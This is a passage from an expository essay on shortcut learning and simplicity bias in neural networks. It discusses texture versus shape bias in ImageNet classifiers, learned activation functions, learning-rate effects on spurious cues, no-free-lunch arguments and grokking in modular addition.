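This matches the contrast Hermann and colleagues found between linear and nonlinear units, and supports the view that nonlinear networks act as if they had a prior favouring small weights. The hidden penalty also weakens with more examples, as the influence of a prior should. The comparison with Hermann and colleagues is indirect, because they trained every layer and their shortcut carried some information of its own.

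Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ with the lowest error on ordinary test data does not minimise reliance on the spurious cue, provided there are enough examples per input coordinate and the coordinates of the core part are uncorrelated and equally variable. This λ is above zero and lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising with λ. A designer who tunes the penalty on data like the training set will therefore choose a model that uses the background. When the core and spurious parts no longer occur together, greater reliance raises the lower bound they derive for the error.

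Some of this reliance is sound inference. If the noise is Gaussian, regression with a suitable λ gives the average prediction under a Gaussian prior on the weights. The data give only a rough estimate of how the boat's pixels determine the label, and the prior doesn't rule out the water, so the regression puts some weight on the water that usually appears with the boat. With a fixed prior, the suitable λ is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the reliance shrinks towards zero as examples are added.

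## Texture and shape in networks trained on ImageNet

In most of the cases so far, researchers planted the simple cue themselves. The best-known case with ordinary photographs comes from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects more by surface texture than by shape. The paper suggested that one could regard this as "a version of Occam's razor", because a network that can classify the images by texture doesn't need to learn much else.

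The suggestion assumes that texture predicts the category about as well as shape does, and that texture is the simpler cue. The first assumption holds up fairly well, but there is little evidence for the second.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,200 images whose shape and texture came from different categories. One showed a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. All four networks had correctly classified the original object and texture images.

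The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

This score leaves out answers that matched neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave the same images to a ResNet-50 they had trained. It chose the shape category for 11.7% of them and the texture category for 48.4%, and so neither for about 40%.

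Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to use shape instead by repainting ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images scored 81%. Its architecture therefore does not force it to rely on texture.

### How far local patches suffice

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) measured how well a network can classify images without seeing the whole object. Their BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50, scores small patches of an image for every category, for example patches of 33 by 33 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. It then averages the scores and ignores where the patches are, so a picture of five loose wheels could score higher as a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

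With 33-pixel patches, the network's five best guesses included the true category for 87.6% of test images. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested the same kinds of network on ordinary and stylised images. Their results, again for the five best guesses, differ slightly from Brendel and Bethge's.

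| Network | Training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50 | stylised | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ordinary | 86.4% | 4.2% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | stylised | 53.0% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | ordinary | 70.0% | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | stylised | 10.9% | 10.0% |

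Local patches thus work almost as well as whole images on ImageNet. The gap of about five percentage points between BagNet and ResNet-50 would amount to nearly 70,000 training images. If seeing more of the object saved just one bit on each of those images, a rule that used the larger view could be nearly 70,000 bits longer and still be worth adopting. A sound learner should therefore use more than small patches, as ResNet-50 did.

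The second row of the table matters more for images in which the cues conflict. The network that relied on shape classified 82.6% of ordinary images correctly, a smaller share than the BagNet with 33-pixel patches. This probably understates how reliable shape is, since repainting an image also damages its outlines. Still, if local patches are at least as reliable as shape, a learner that weighs cues by reliability has good reason to call the cat an elephant, even without a preference for simple rules.

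### Is texture the simpler rule?

Hermann and colleagues compared how easily networks learn shape and texture when trained on labels for one or the other. Their cleanest test used Navon figures, in which many copies of a small letter form a large one, such as an H made of small S's. The large letter counted as the shape and the small letter as the texture. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter than the small one.

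Marty and colleagues' measure treats a rule as short if a network learns it from few examples. By that measure, the large letter was the simpler cue for AlexNet. However, a small letter is also a shape, so the test compares large patterns with small ones, and its result might not apply to outlines and fur. The networks also learned shape from the style-transfer images when the labels followed shape, but the researchers warn that nobody knows how much shape and texture information survives in those images.

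Hermann and Lampinen's experiment, described earlier, supports the same conclusion, because shape was easier to decode than texture from their networks both before and after training. If texture were generally the simpler cue for such networks, it should have been easier to decode than shape.

Whether texture or shape is simpler depends on which programs are compared. A program that recognises an object from its parts and their arrangement must do everything a patch-counting program does, and more. But a program that recognises a silhouette can ignore the surface, and the outline of a bottle probably takes fewer numbers to describe than the look of fur in every kind of light.

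Networks that classify by texture also learn much about shape. Hermann and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the internal activity of ImageNet-trained AlexNet and ResNet-50. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, these classifiers identified the shape of a cue-conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%, where chance was 6.25%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. In both networks, shape was harder to decode from later layers, so the networks had extracted shape information but used little of it to classify images.

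Networks may prefer texture partly because ImageNet's categories include many dog breeds with similar outlines, which texture helps to tell apart. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training networks on tasks that do not use the category labels, then adding a final classifier trained on ImageNet. Training to detect how far each image had been rotated raised ResNet-50's shape score from 21.9% to 32.3% and AlexNet's from 29.8% to 47.0%. Another task without labels lowered ResNet-50's score to 14.4%. The categories therefore explain at most part of the preference. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference in a network trained on Open Images, another photograph collection.

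### What cropping does to shape

In standard training, a network is rarely trained on whole photographs, because the training program cuts a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of each image and stretches it to full size. A rectangle cut from an elephant's flank shows the animal's skin but not its outline, so cropping makes shape a less reliable cue.

Hermann and colleagues found that training on crops from the centre of the image, instead of random crops, raised ResNet-50's shape score from 19.5% to 28.4%. The scores of three other networks rose too. Designers use random crops because they improve accuracy. ResNet-50 classified 76.6% of test images correctly after training with random crops, but only 70.7% after training with central ones. A designer who wants a network to use shape but crops most of it away has not given the network data that supports the intended rule.

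The researchers then made texture less reliable by distorting the colours of training images, blurring them and adding noise. Together these changes raised the shape score from 19.5% to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the image raised it to 48.7%, and stronger distortions with three times as much training raised it to 62.2%. By then, the network's accuracy on sketches had risen from 22.4% to 30.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen from 76.6% to 71.1%.

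Networks that rely on shape can be at least as accurate on ordinary photographs as those that rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary and stylised images together, then on ordinary images alone. It reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the comparison network, but it had also trained for longer. Hermann and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to have higher shape scores, which suggests that shape provides information that texture lacks.

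Unlike the networks that ignored Shah and colleagues' slabs, these networks relied more on shape when texture became less reliable, as a sound learner would. It is harder to say whether they shifted far enough. For the amplified cues in the previous section, researchers could calculate how much weight an optimal classifier would give to each. Nobody can do this for ImageNet, so the networks could be making a moderate error of inference that doesn't show up in their scores.

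### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding itself. They argue that the "texture" in the cue-conflict images also contained colours and pieces of outline. This texture covered the background as well as the object, so it could influence the network from a much larger area. People answered by clicking icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

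A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the complaint about the background. When they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the rest of the image white, the networks' texture bias was weaker. They considered these images harder to interpret because a patterned silhouette separates texture from shape less clearly.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue from an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the tiles, using nine tiles to disrupt the overall shape and 36 to disrupt the shapes of parts as well. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 images, and this time people chose from written category names.

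The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Surfaces smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
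| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy on images without fine texture but lost almost three quarters of it when the researchers cut each image into 36 tiles and shuffled them. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent preference for texture.

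The comparison is uneven. In the researchers' own measurements, at nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about half of an image's texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of its shape. A network that depended equally on both cues could therefore lose much more accuracy from the shuffling.

Shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet. The 36 tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch fits inside one tile in only 2% to 3% of its possible positions. With nine tiles, it fits in more than 40%. A BagNet, which doesn't use the arrangement of patches, would therefore probably also do much worse with 36 tiles than with nine. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these artefacts may affect the results and that suppression never removes a cue completely.

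Some of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would call the outline of each bottle local shape. Brendel and Bethge found that their patch-based networks drew much of their evidence from the edges of objects and from parts such as eyes, legs and beaks. So all three groups have evidence that older networks depend heavily on local detail.

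Whether a rule based on local detail is a shortcut depends on the detail. A flamingo's beak is part of the flamingo, so a rule that uses it is at least partly the intended one. But the BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a green background, a rule that would fail on a tench in the water. They learned it because people who catch a tench like to be photographed holding it.

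The two methods also measure different things. Removing a cue tests whether a network can classify images without it, and the network may do well by using another cue instead. Setting cues against each other shows which one the network relies on when they conflict. A network could pass the smoothing test by using shape when texture is missing, and still classify the cat as an elephant.

### Newer networks

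Burgert and colleagues' results for other networks suggest that training matters at least as much as architecture. A modern training recipe, with stronger image distortions and a longer schedule, more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept on images cut into 36 shuffled tiles. Some of those distortions resemble the shuffling, though, so part of the gain may come from training on similar images. EfficientNet, a later design, did no better than the basic ResNet-50.

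CLIP, which learned to match images with written captions, came closest to people, within about three percentage points in every column. The plain vision transformer in the table has the same number of parameters but retained less accuracy in every test. Training on captions may lead a network to use the features of an object that people find important, but CLIP was also trained on different images, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

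These figures are not shape scores like those Geirhos and colleagues reported, so they do not measure how often CLIP would call the cat an elephant. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies that found less texture bias in vision transformers and closer agreement with people in vision-language models. The transformers' lower texture bias may not come from attention, the operation that lets them relate distant parts of an image. When Hermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with attention in place of convolution, its shape score was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version.

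### Why people choose shape

When people's answers to the cue-conflict images matched either cue, they nearly always matched the shape. Another group still favoured shape after Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore it and choose the texture. Applying Occam's razor more strictly than networks do would not give people this preference for shape. A stricter razor might divide a rule's probability by four for each extra bit instead of by two, which increases the odds in favour of the shorter rule but does not change which rule is shorter. If texture is the shorter rule for some learner, a stricter razor makes that learner favour texture even more.

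Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, measured simplicity preferences directly, in a task without objects or textures. Participants saw two shapes, such as a point and a line, and a cloud of ten dots scattered around a hidden position on one of them. They had to say which shape the dots came from. A line is the more flexible explanation because the hidden position could be anywhere along it. Bayes' rule accounts for this by averaging over the positions:

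P(dots | shape) = ∫ P(dots | position) × w(position) d(position)

where w spreads the prior probability over the shape. Suppose the point is at (0, 0), the line runs from (−½, 1) to (½, 1), and the dots have a standard deviation of 1 and are centred on (0, ½), equally far from both. Most positions on the line fit the dots less well than its nearest position does, so the average is lower, and the odds are about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the point.

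The researchers tested 202 people on four versions of the task, each varying a different kind of flexibility. They scaled the results so that 0 means no preference for simplicity and 1 means the preference of an ideal Bayesian. People preferred simplicity more strongly than the ideal when shapes differed in their number of dimensions, as with the point and the line (4.66), or in how they curved near the dots (2.21). Their preference was close to ideal when the best-fitting position was at the end of a shape (1.12), but too weak when shapes differed in overall size (0.23).

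A second group of 201 people only had to choose the shape closest to the centre of the dots. Preferring simplicity hurts performance on this task, but they showed much the same preferences as the first group. Neural networks trained on the original task came close to the ideal, while networks trained to choose the closest shape showed almost no preference for simplicity. In this task, people already had the preference, while networks acquired it only when training rewarded it.

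The experiment concerns the flexibility of an explanation, not the length of a rule for sorting pictures, so it is not direct evidence of why people see a cat. But it makes it less plausible that people choose shape because they have an unusually good general sense of simplicity.

Experience is a more likely reason for the difference between people and networks. Hermann and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data each has seen, and point out that people see objects in much more varied light than the well-lit photographs in most datasets. People also recognise objects in line drawings and cave paintings, which have little texture. Someone who has relied on shape in all these conditions has evidence that shape is reliable, which ImageNet does not contain. In Bayesian terms, that evidence is part of their prior when they see a new picture.

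Which cues are easy also depends on the learner's senses. In their later review of shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and their apparent skill disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

Whether shape or texture is the right cue also depends on the purpose of the classification. A knife cuts because of its shape, so people who want to use one have good reason to classify it by shape. But many categories in aerial and satellite images, such as fields and residential areas, differ mainly in texture, so a network that relied on texture there would be following the intended rule. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on such images, smoothing the surfaces reduced accuracy far more than it did with everyday photographs.

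## What happens when the learner is changed and the data are not

People and networks can sort the same picture by different cues because they start with different priors. If a preference for simple rules leads networks to take shortcuts, a network with a weaker preference should learn a different rule from the same training data. Researchers have tested this by changing the network or how they train it, but not the data.

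### Learning a new activation function

Earlier work had traced much of the simplicity bias to the ReLU activation function, so *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* searches for activation functions that suit particular tasks better. Each candidate is a curve through about 50 adjustable points, so it can take almost any shape. An inner loop trains a network from random weights while the curve stays fixed. An outer loop measures that network's error on separate validation data, moves the points to reduce it, and starts again with new weights. The researchers then freeze the finished curve and use it like any other activation function.

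They measure a network's complexity by following its output f along a straight line between two training examples with different labels, and adding up the changes from each point to the next:

|f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| + …

The measure is the average of this total variation over 200 such lines, after a correction that gives every linear function a complexity of zero. It is high for functions that rise and fall often. It is not a description length, since a short program can produce a fine checkerboard with a very high total variation.

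*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* reports the accuracy of learned activation functions in networks with four hidden layers, on image datasets including Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On ordinary classification, the learned functions hardly improved on ReLU, and when the search started from ReLU, it ended near GeLU, a popular smooth variant. The gains were larger when the network had to give the class as a single number on a scale instead of choosing among ten categories.

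| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7% | 73.9% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| Learned on the same dataset | 79.7% | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.6% |
| Learned on CIFAR-10 | 57.6% | 74.5% | 41.0% | 22.6% |
| Learned on all four | 76.2% | 72.8% | 45.0% | 17.4% |

On these tasks, the more accurate networks also computed more complex functions. But no new function was better everywhere. The one learned on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST by 19 percentage points, and the one learned on all four datasets raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on average.

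Results were similar on 16 tabular datasets, which hold records such as credit histories. ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Simple functions worked better on some datasets and complex ones on others. The failures of ReLU show that a preference for smooth functions can rank worse rules for a task above better ones. They are not shortcuts, because the test data in all these experiments came from the same source as the training data.

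The researchers also randomly changed the weights of trained networks. Changing the weights of the most accurate network they examined produced much more complex functions than changing those of the ReLU network. This fits the evidence from networks with random weights that the architecture itself makes some functions more common than others.

### What the validation images contained

To test shortcuts, the researchers made collages of an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, with ten classes instead of the two that Shah and colleagues used. In the training collages, either tile was enough to identify the class. The ReLU network relied on the digit, and its accuracy was at chance, 10%, when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then learned one activation function to favour the digit and another to favour the photograph. Each shifted the network towards the intended tile,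 although the training collages were the same.

This confirms that the choice between tied rules depends on the learner. However, in the outer loop, the researchers fitted the activation function that favours photographs using validation collages in which only the photograph predicted the label, which separates the two rules. The final network never trained on these collages, but its activation function already reflected them. At ten bits per point, a curve with 50 points can hold 500 bits, far more than the one bit needed to specify which of two tiles matters.

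The effect also wore off with enough training, and the networks went back to relying mainly on digits, so the designers would have to stop early. To know when to stop, they would again need collages whose tiles indicate different labels.

The paper concludes that shortcut learning is a side effect of the simplicity bias. The collage experiment supports this less directly than it seems to, because the paper reports accuracy on the collages but not complexity. In the regression task on SVHN, networks with different activation functions differed in accuracy even at the same complexity. Changing the activation function therefore affects more than the strength of the simplicity bias, and some other effect may have made the networks use the photographs.

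### Larger steps and confident mistakes

A simpler change is to raise the learning rate, which sets how far gradient descent moves the weights at each step. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that networks trained with large learning rates rely less on spurious cues. In its main experiments, the intended cue always predicts the label and the simpler cue sometimes fails, so there is a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

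In one dataset, a digit's colour matched its class in 97.5% of the training images. In others, the simpler cue was either a type of image corruption or an MNIST digit next to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and it was wrong 10% of the time. Another dataset used the stars and moons, with 10% of the training shapes in the wrong part of the picture. The learners were fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Most of the networks trained until they made no errors on the training set.

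Across datasets and architectures, models trained with higher learning rates were more accurate on test images in which the simpler cue was uninformative. In the plots for a ResNet18, the lowest and highest accuracies differ by roughly 15 to 25 percentage points on the coloured digits, the corrupted images and the collages. On the coloured digits, accuracy rose from about 70% to about 90%. On ImageNet, which had no planted cue, ordinary test accuracy varied by only one or two points.

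With the coloured digits, relying on colour was an error of inference. A colour rule that is right 97.5% of the time leaves about 0.25 bits to encode per label, almost 15,000 bits for MNIST's 60,000 training images. Blier and Ollivier encoded all the labels in about 4,100 bits, including the bits needed to learn the digit shapes. So even if we measure a rule's length by how long a network takes to learn it, the data justified switching to shape. The large learning rates brought the networks closer to what a sound learner would do, though 90% accuracy is still well below what networks achieve on ordinary MNIST.

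Barsbey and colleagues propose a mechanism based on the training examples that contradict the shortcut. Networks tend to learn the simple cue first, and at that stage they misclassify these examples. A large learning rate makes the network's output scores grow quickly, so it makes these mistakes with great confidence. With two classes, if the scores favour the shortcut's answer by a margin of s, the standard loss is

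ln(1 + e^(−s)) when the shortcut is right, and ln(1 + e^s) when it is wrong.

Suppose the shortcut is wrong on 10% of the examples. These examples account for 32% of the total loss at s = 1 and 99% at s = 5, so at s = 5 almost all the pressure on the weights comes from them. With a small learning rate, this pressure stays weaker, and the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions, much as Shah and colleagues' networks did with their noisy points.

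In support of this account, the researchers show that networks were more accurate on the balanced test images when contradicting examples had made up a larger share of the loss at its peak. This is a correlation, and they describe their explanation as far from complete. The mechanism also depends on examples that contradict the shortcut. Scimeca and colleagues' diagonal set has none, so a network that sorts by colour makes no mistakes for a larger learning rate to amplify.

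Larger learning rates made the networks simpler in one sense, because they became easier to compress. When the researchers removed between 10% and 90% of each network, those trained with large learning rates kept more of their accuracy. This kind of compressibility is only loosely related to description length, but the result is consistent with the description-length formula. A colour rule with 1,500 memorised exceptions can take more bits to describe than a rule about shape. A learner can therefore avoid this shortcut by applying Occam's razor more thoroughly, counting the exceptions as well as the rule.

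### Choosing among many trained networks

When the cues are tied, designers can also train networks that use different cues and choose between them afterwards. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many networks together on the same images and penalised them for being alike. For each pair of networks, they compared the gradients of the outputs with respect to the inputs, which show what each network's answer is sensitive to. They then minimised

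classification error + λ × (sum of the products of the gradients)

where the sum runs over all pairs of networks and all training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the methods that Benoit and colleagues studied, this one needs no unlabelled images in which the cues disagree.

They tested it on collages of four tiles, any one of which was enough to tell the two classes apart. The table shows the best network's accuracy on test images in which only one tile was informative. With two classes, guessing gives 50%.

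| | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Best of 96 varied networks | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Network trained with only that tile informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The ordinary networks differed only in their random seeds, and all of them used the MNIST digit. In the varied collection, each network was typically good at one tile. The figures in the second row apply only if someone already knows which tile matters and picks the best network for it. Teney and colleagues argue that avoiding shortcuts requires information that the training examples lack, and they present their method as a way to supply it after training. Choosing one of 96 networks takes less than seven bits of information, but none of it can come from the training collages. The designers could instead use a small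 set of images in which the cues disagree, or an expert could check which part of the image each network responds to.

The method also worked on photographs of six activities, though the gain was small. The training photographs showed each activity in a typical setting, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs showed it in a different one, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 networks scored 67.1%, compared with 64.9% without the penalty. The researchers point out that the same photographs and labels could equally have been intended for teaching a network to recognise places. The method also doesn't guarantee that any network in a collection will follow the intended rule. A network may mix the intended cue with a spurious one if there are too few networks, and each may learn only part of the intended rule if there are too many.

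### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a prior that would make such choices unnecessary by favouring the right rule on every possible task. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) discusses two versions. David Wolpert's, mentioned earlier, states that no learner beats random guessing on average over all possible tasks. This is because, for any labelling that fits the training set and marks a certain unseen image as a car, another labelling fits equally well and differs only in marking that image as a truck. Any guess about the image is right for exactly one of the two. The other version states that for every learner there is a task on which it will probably do badly but another learner does perfectly.

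Goldblum and colleagues reply that Wolpert's average gives equal weight to every labelling, and that nearly all labellings are random noise. At most one in 2^99 can be compressed by 100 bits or more. But the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of real image datasets, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, to well below their original size.

They also present evidence that networks prefer labels of this kind even in unfamiliar domains. They turned rows from tables of data, such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per entry and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks did well although the images had no spatial structure, and an upper bound on test error, calculated from the networks' compressed size, came close to the measured error. Language models showed the same tendency. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that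 took longer formulas to generate, and GPT-2 models with random weights favoured repetitive sequences.

This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity suits many real tasks, and the work on activation functions accepts that this is true on average. The preference is more doubtful as a principle. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue, as Shalizi did, that the theorems of learning theory do not favor an individual rule for being simple. They add that calling a network's bias "simplicity" can make a substantive assumption about the world look like a familiar rule of method. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) similarly describes a prior that happens to match real data as interesting but strictly unjustified.

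Even if the assumption is true, a learner cannot use it to determine which of two simple rules the designers meant. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a learner generalises badly from cases where the test examples come from a different source. They calculate that if designers chose among 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples, validation and test error would very probably differ by less than 3.4 percentage points. But this holds only for test examples that resemble the validation set, and a model that relies on a shortcut will pass validation if the shortcut works on that set.

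Suppose two teams use Shah and colleagues' collages of digits and vehicles, one to train a network that sorts digits and the other to train one that sorts vehicles. Training never pairs a zero with a truck, and any answer on such a collage is right for one team and wrong for the other. A learner that receives only the original collages therefore averages 50% accuracy across the two teams on these images, whatever its prior. This is a no-free-lunch result with only two target rules. Both rules are simple, so the result holds even if real data favour simple rules.

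Changing the prior can only change which team gets the network it wants. Learning the prior from the same collages would not help either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that learning a bias requires a further bias, which experience cannot supply. To get two different networks, the teams have to give the learner different information through the architecture, a validation set or their choice among finished networks.

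## Modular addition, where the general rule is also the short one

In most of the cases so far, the designers didn't want the simpler rule. Modular addition is the usual example of the opposite. A small network trained on it first memorises the answers in its training set and learns the general rule much later, although the general rule is by far the shorter description of the data. People cite this eventual switch as evidence that training favours compact general algorithms.

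### Five dials

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind language models. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes before 6.

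The model soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. In effect, it places each number on five dials with 113 marks each. Going up by one number turns the hand of the first dial by 14 marks, and the hands of the others by 35, 41, 42 and 52. Turning a hand for a and then for b leaves it at the position for a + b, and the dial takes care of the wrapping. The network stores these positions as sines and cosines and combines them with the usual trigonometric identities. It then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

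Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. One dial would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would then score 0.998 against 1. With these five dials, weighted equally, the best wrong answer scores about 2.6 against 5.

To check this account, the researchers deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70%. During training, the dials began to form after about 1,400 epochs, when the network had finished memorising, and they were in place well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised.

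### A table against a formula

An answer between 0 and 112 takes log2 113, or 6.82, bits to write down. A table of the 3,831 training answers therefore takes about 26,000 bits, and each further pair adds 6.82. The general rule has a fixed length of 72 bits when written in Python as the nine characters "(a+b)%113". By the crossover formula, the rule is the shorter description once there are 11 pairs.

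Nanda and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation of grokking. Memorising becomes more complex as the training set grows, while the general rule does not, so above some size the general rule must be simpler. They call this explanation speculative, and it does not define "complexity" for a network whose training penalises large weights rather than long programs.

A rule can be shorter to describe and still need larger weights. A rule with one dial is shorter to describe than a rule with five, but if the waves have the same total strength, it separates the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong one by about 300 times less. It therefore needs much larger weights to reach the same confidence.

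### Efficient circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues replace length with a measure based on the size of the weights. They use "circuit" to mean a mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers. Even after a network answers every training pair correctly, it can lower its loss by raising the scores of the right answers, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights.

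The general rule already gives the right answer for new training pairs, so a circuit that implements it needs no extra weight as the training set grows. A memorising circuit needs more weight for nearly every added pair, so it should become less efficient. At some critical training-set size, the two circuits are equally efficient.

Varma and colleagues tested this on networks that contained only one kind of circuit. To get pure memorisation, they trained networks on random answers. For the general rule, they used networks that had been trained on large sets of examples and got their scores almost entirely from the dials. The memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given score when they had more examples, but the networks using the general rule did not.

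Efficiency explains why the general rule eventually takes over, but the delay occurs only if the general circuit is also slower to learn. In a simple simulation, the researchers built two lookup tables, one general and one memorising, and let gradient descent adjust how strongly each affected the output. The delay appeared when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn. When they made it equally fast, there was no delay, and when they made it less efficient, it never took over.

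### Retraining on fewer pairs

The account predicts that a network will return to memorising if retrained on a set smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on between 390 and 1,494 of those pairs. With the smallest sets, the networks still answered their training pairs correctly but lost almost all their accuracy on the others. Changing the strength of weight decay hardly affected the set size at which this happened. The theory also predicts this, because the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient. The researchers call the reversal "ungrokking" and found it in many other tasks of this kind.

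By program length, this was a mistake. The table for 390 pairs takes about 2,700 bits, while the rule the networks lost takes 72 bits in Python. A Bayesian who had seen all the pairs would also have kept the rule, because Bayesian updating does not discard earlier evidence, but gradient descent reduces the loss only on the current training set. By weight size, the change was consistent with what training rewarded.

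Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. In at least six, accuracy rose late and ended at a middling level, 83% in one case. Others stayed near that level for millions of epochs before they generalised fully.

The critical size varies between networks, however. One new network reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while retrained networks reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. The researchers conclude that the idea of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. If 800 to 1,000 pairs is the point of balance, the general rule needs weights about as large in the retrained networks as a table of 5,500 to 6,800 bits would. This conversion is rough, because weight size may not grow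 in proportion to bits.

Nanda and colleagues' experiments with other training sets also show that length alone doesn't determine the outcome. All the networks below had the same strength of weight decay.

| Modulus | Share of pairs used | Bits in the table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 4,800 | memorised only |
| 113 | 20% | 17,400 | memorised only, over 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30% | 26,000 | generalised late |
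| 113 | 60% | 52,000 | generalised at once |
| 401 | 10% | 139,000 | memorised only |
| 401 | 20% | 278,000 | generalised at once |

A network has to learn where each number belongs on the dials, so its general rule is longer for a modulus of 401 than for 113. But storing 401 positions on each of five dials takes only about 17,000 bits, far less than the 139,000-bit table that the network kept. Training may have ended too soon. With a modulus of 113, Varma and colleagues trained networks for much longer and saw some generalise from fewer pairs than the 20% in the table.

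### Later tests of the weight account

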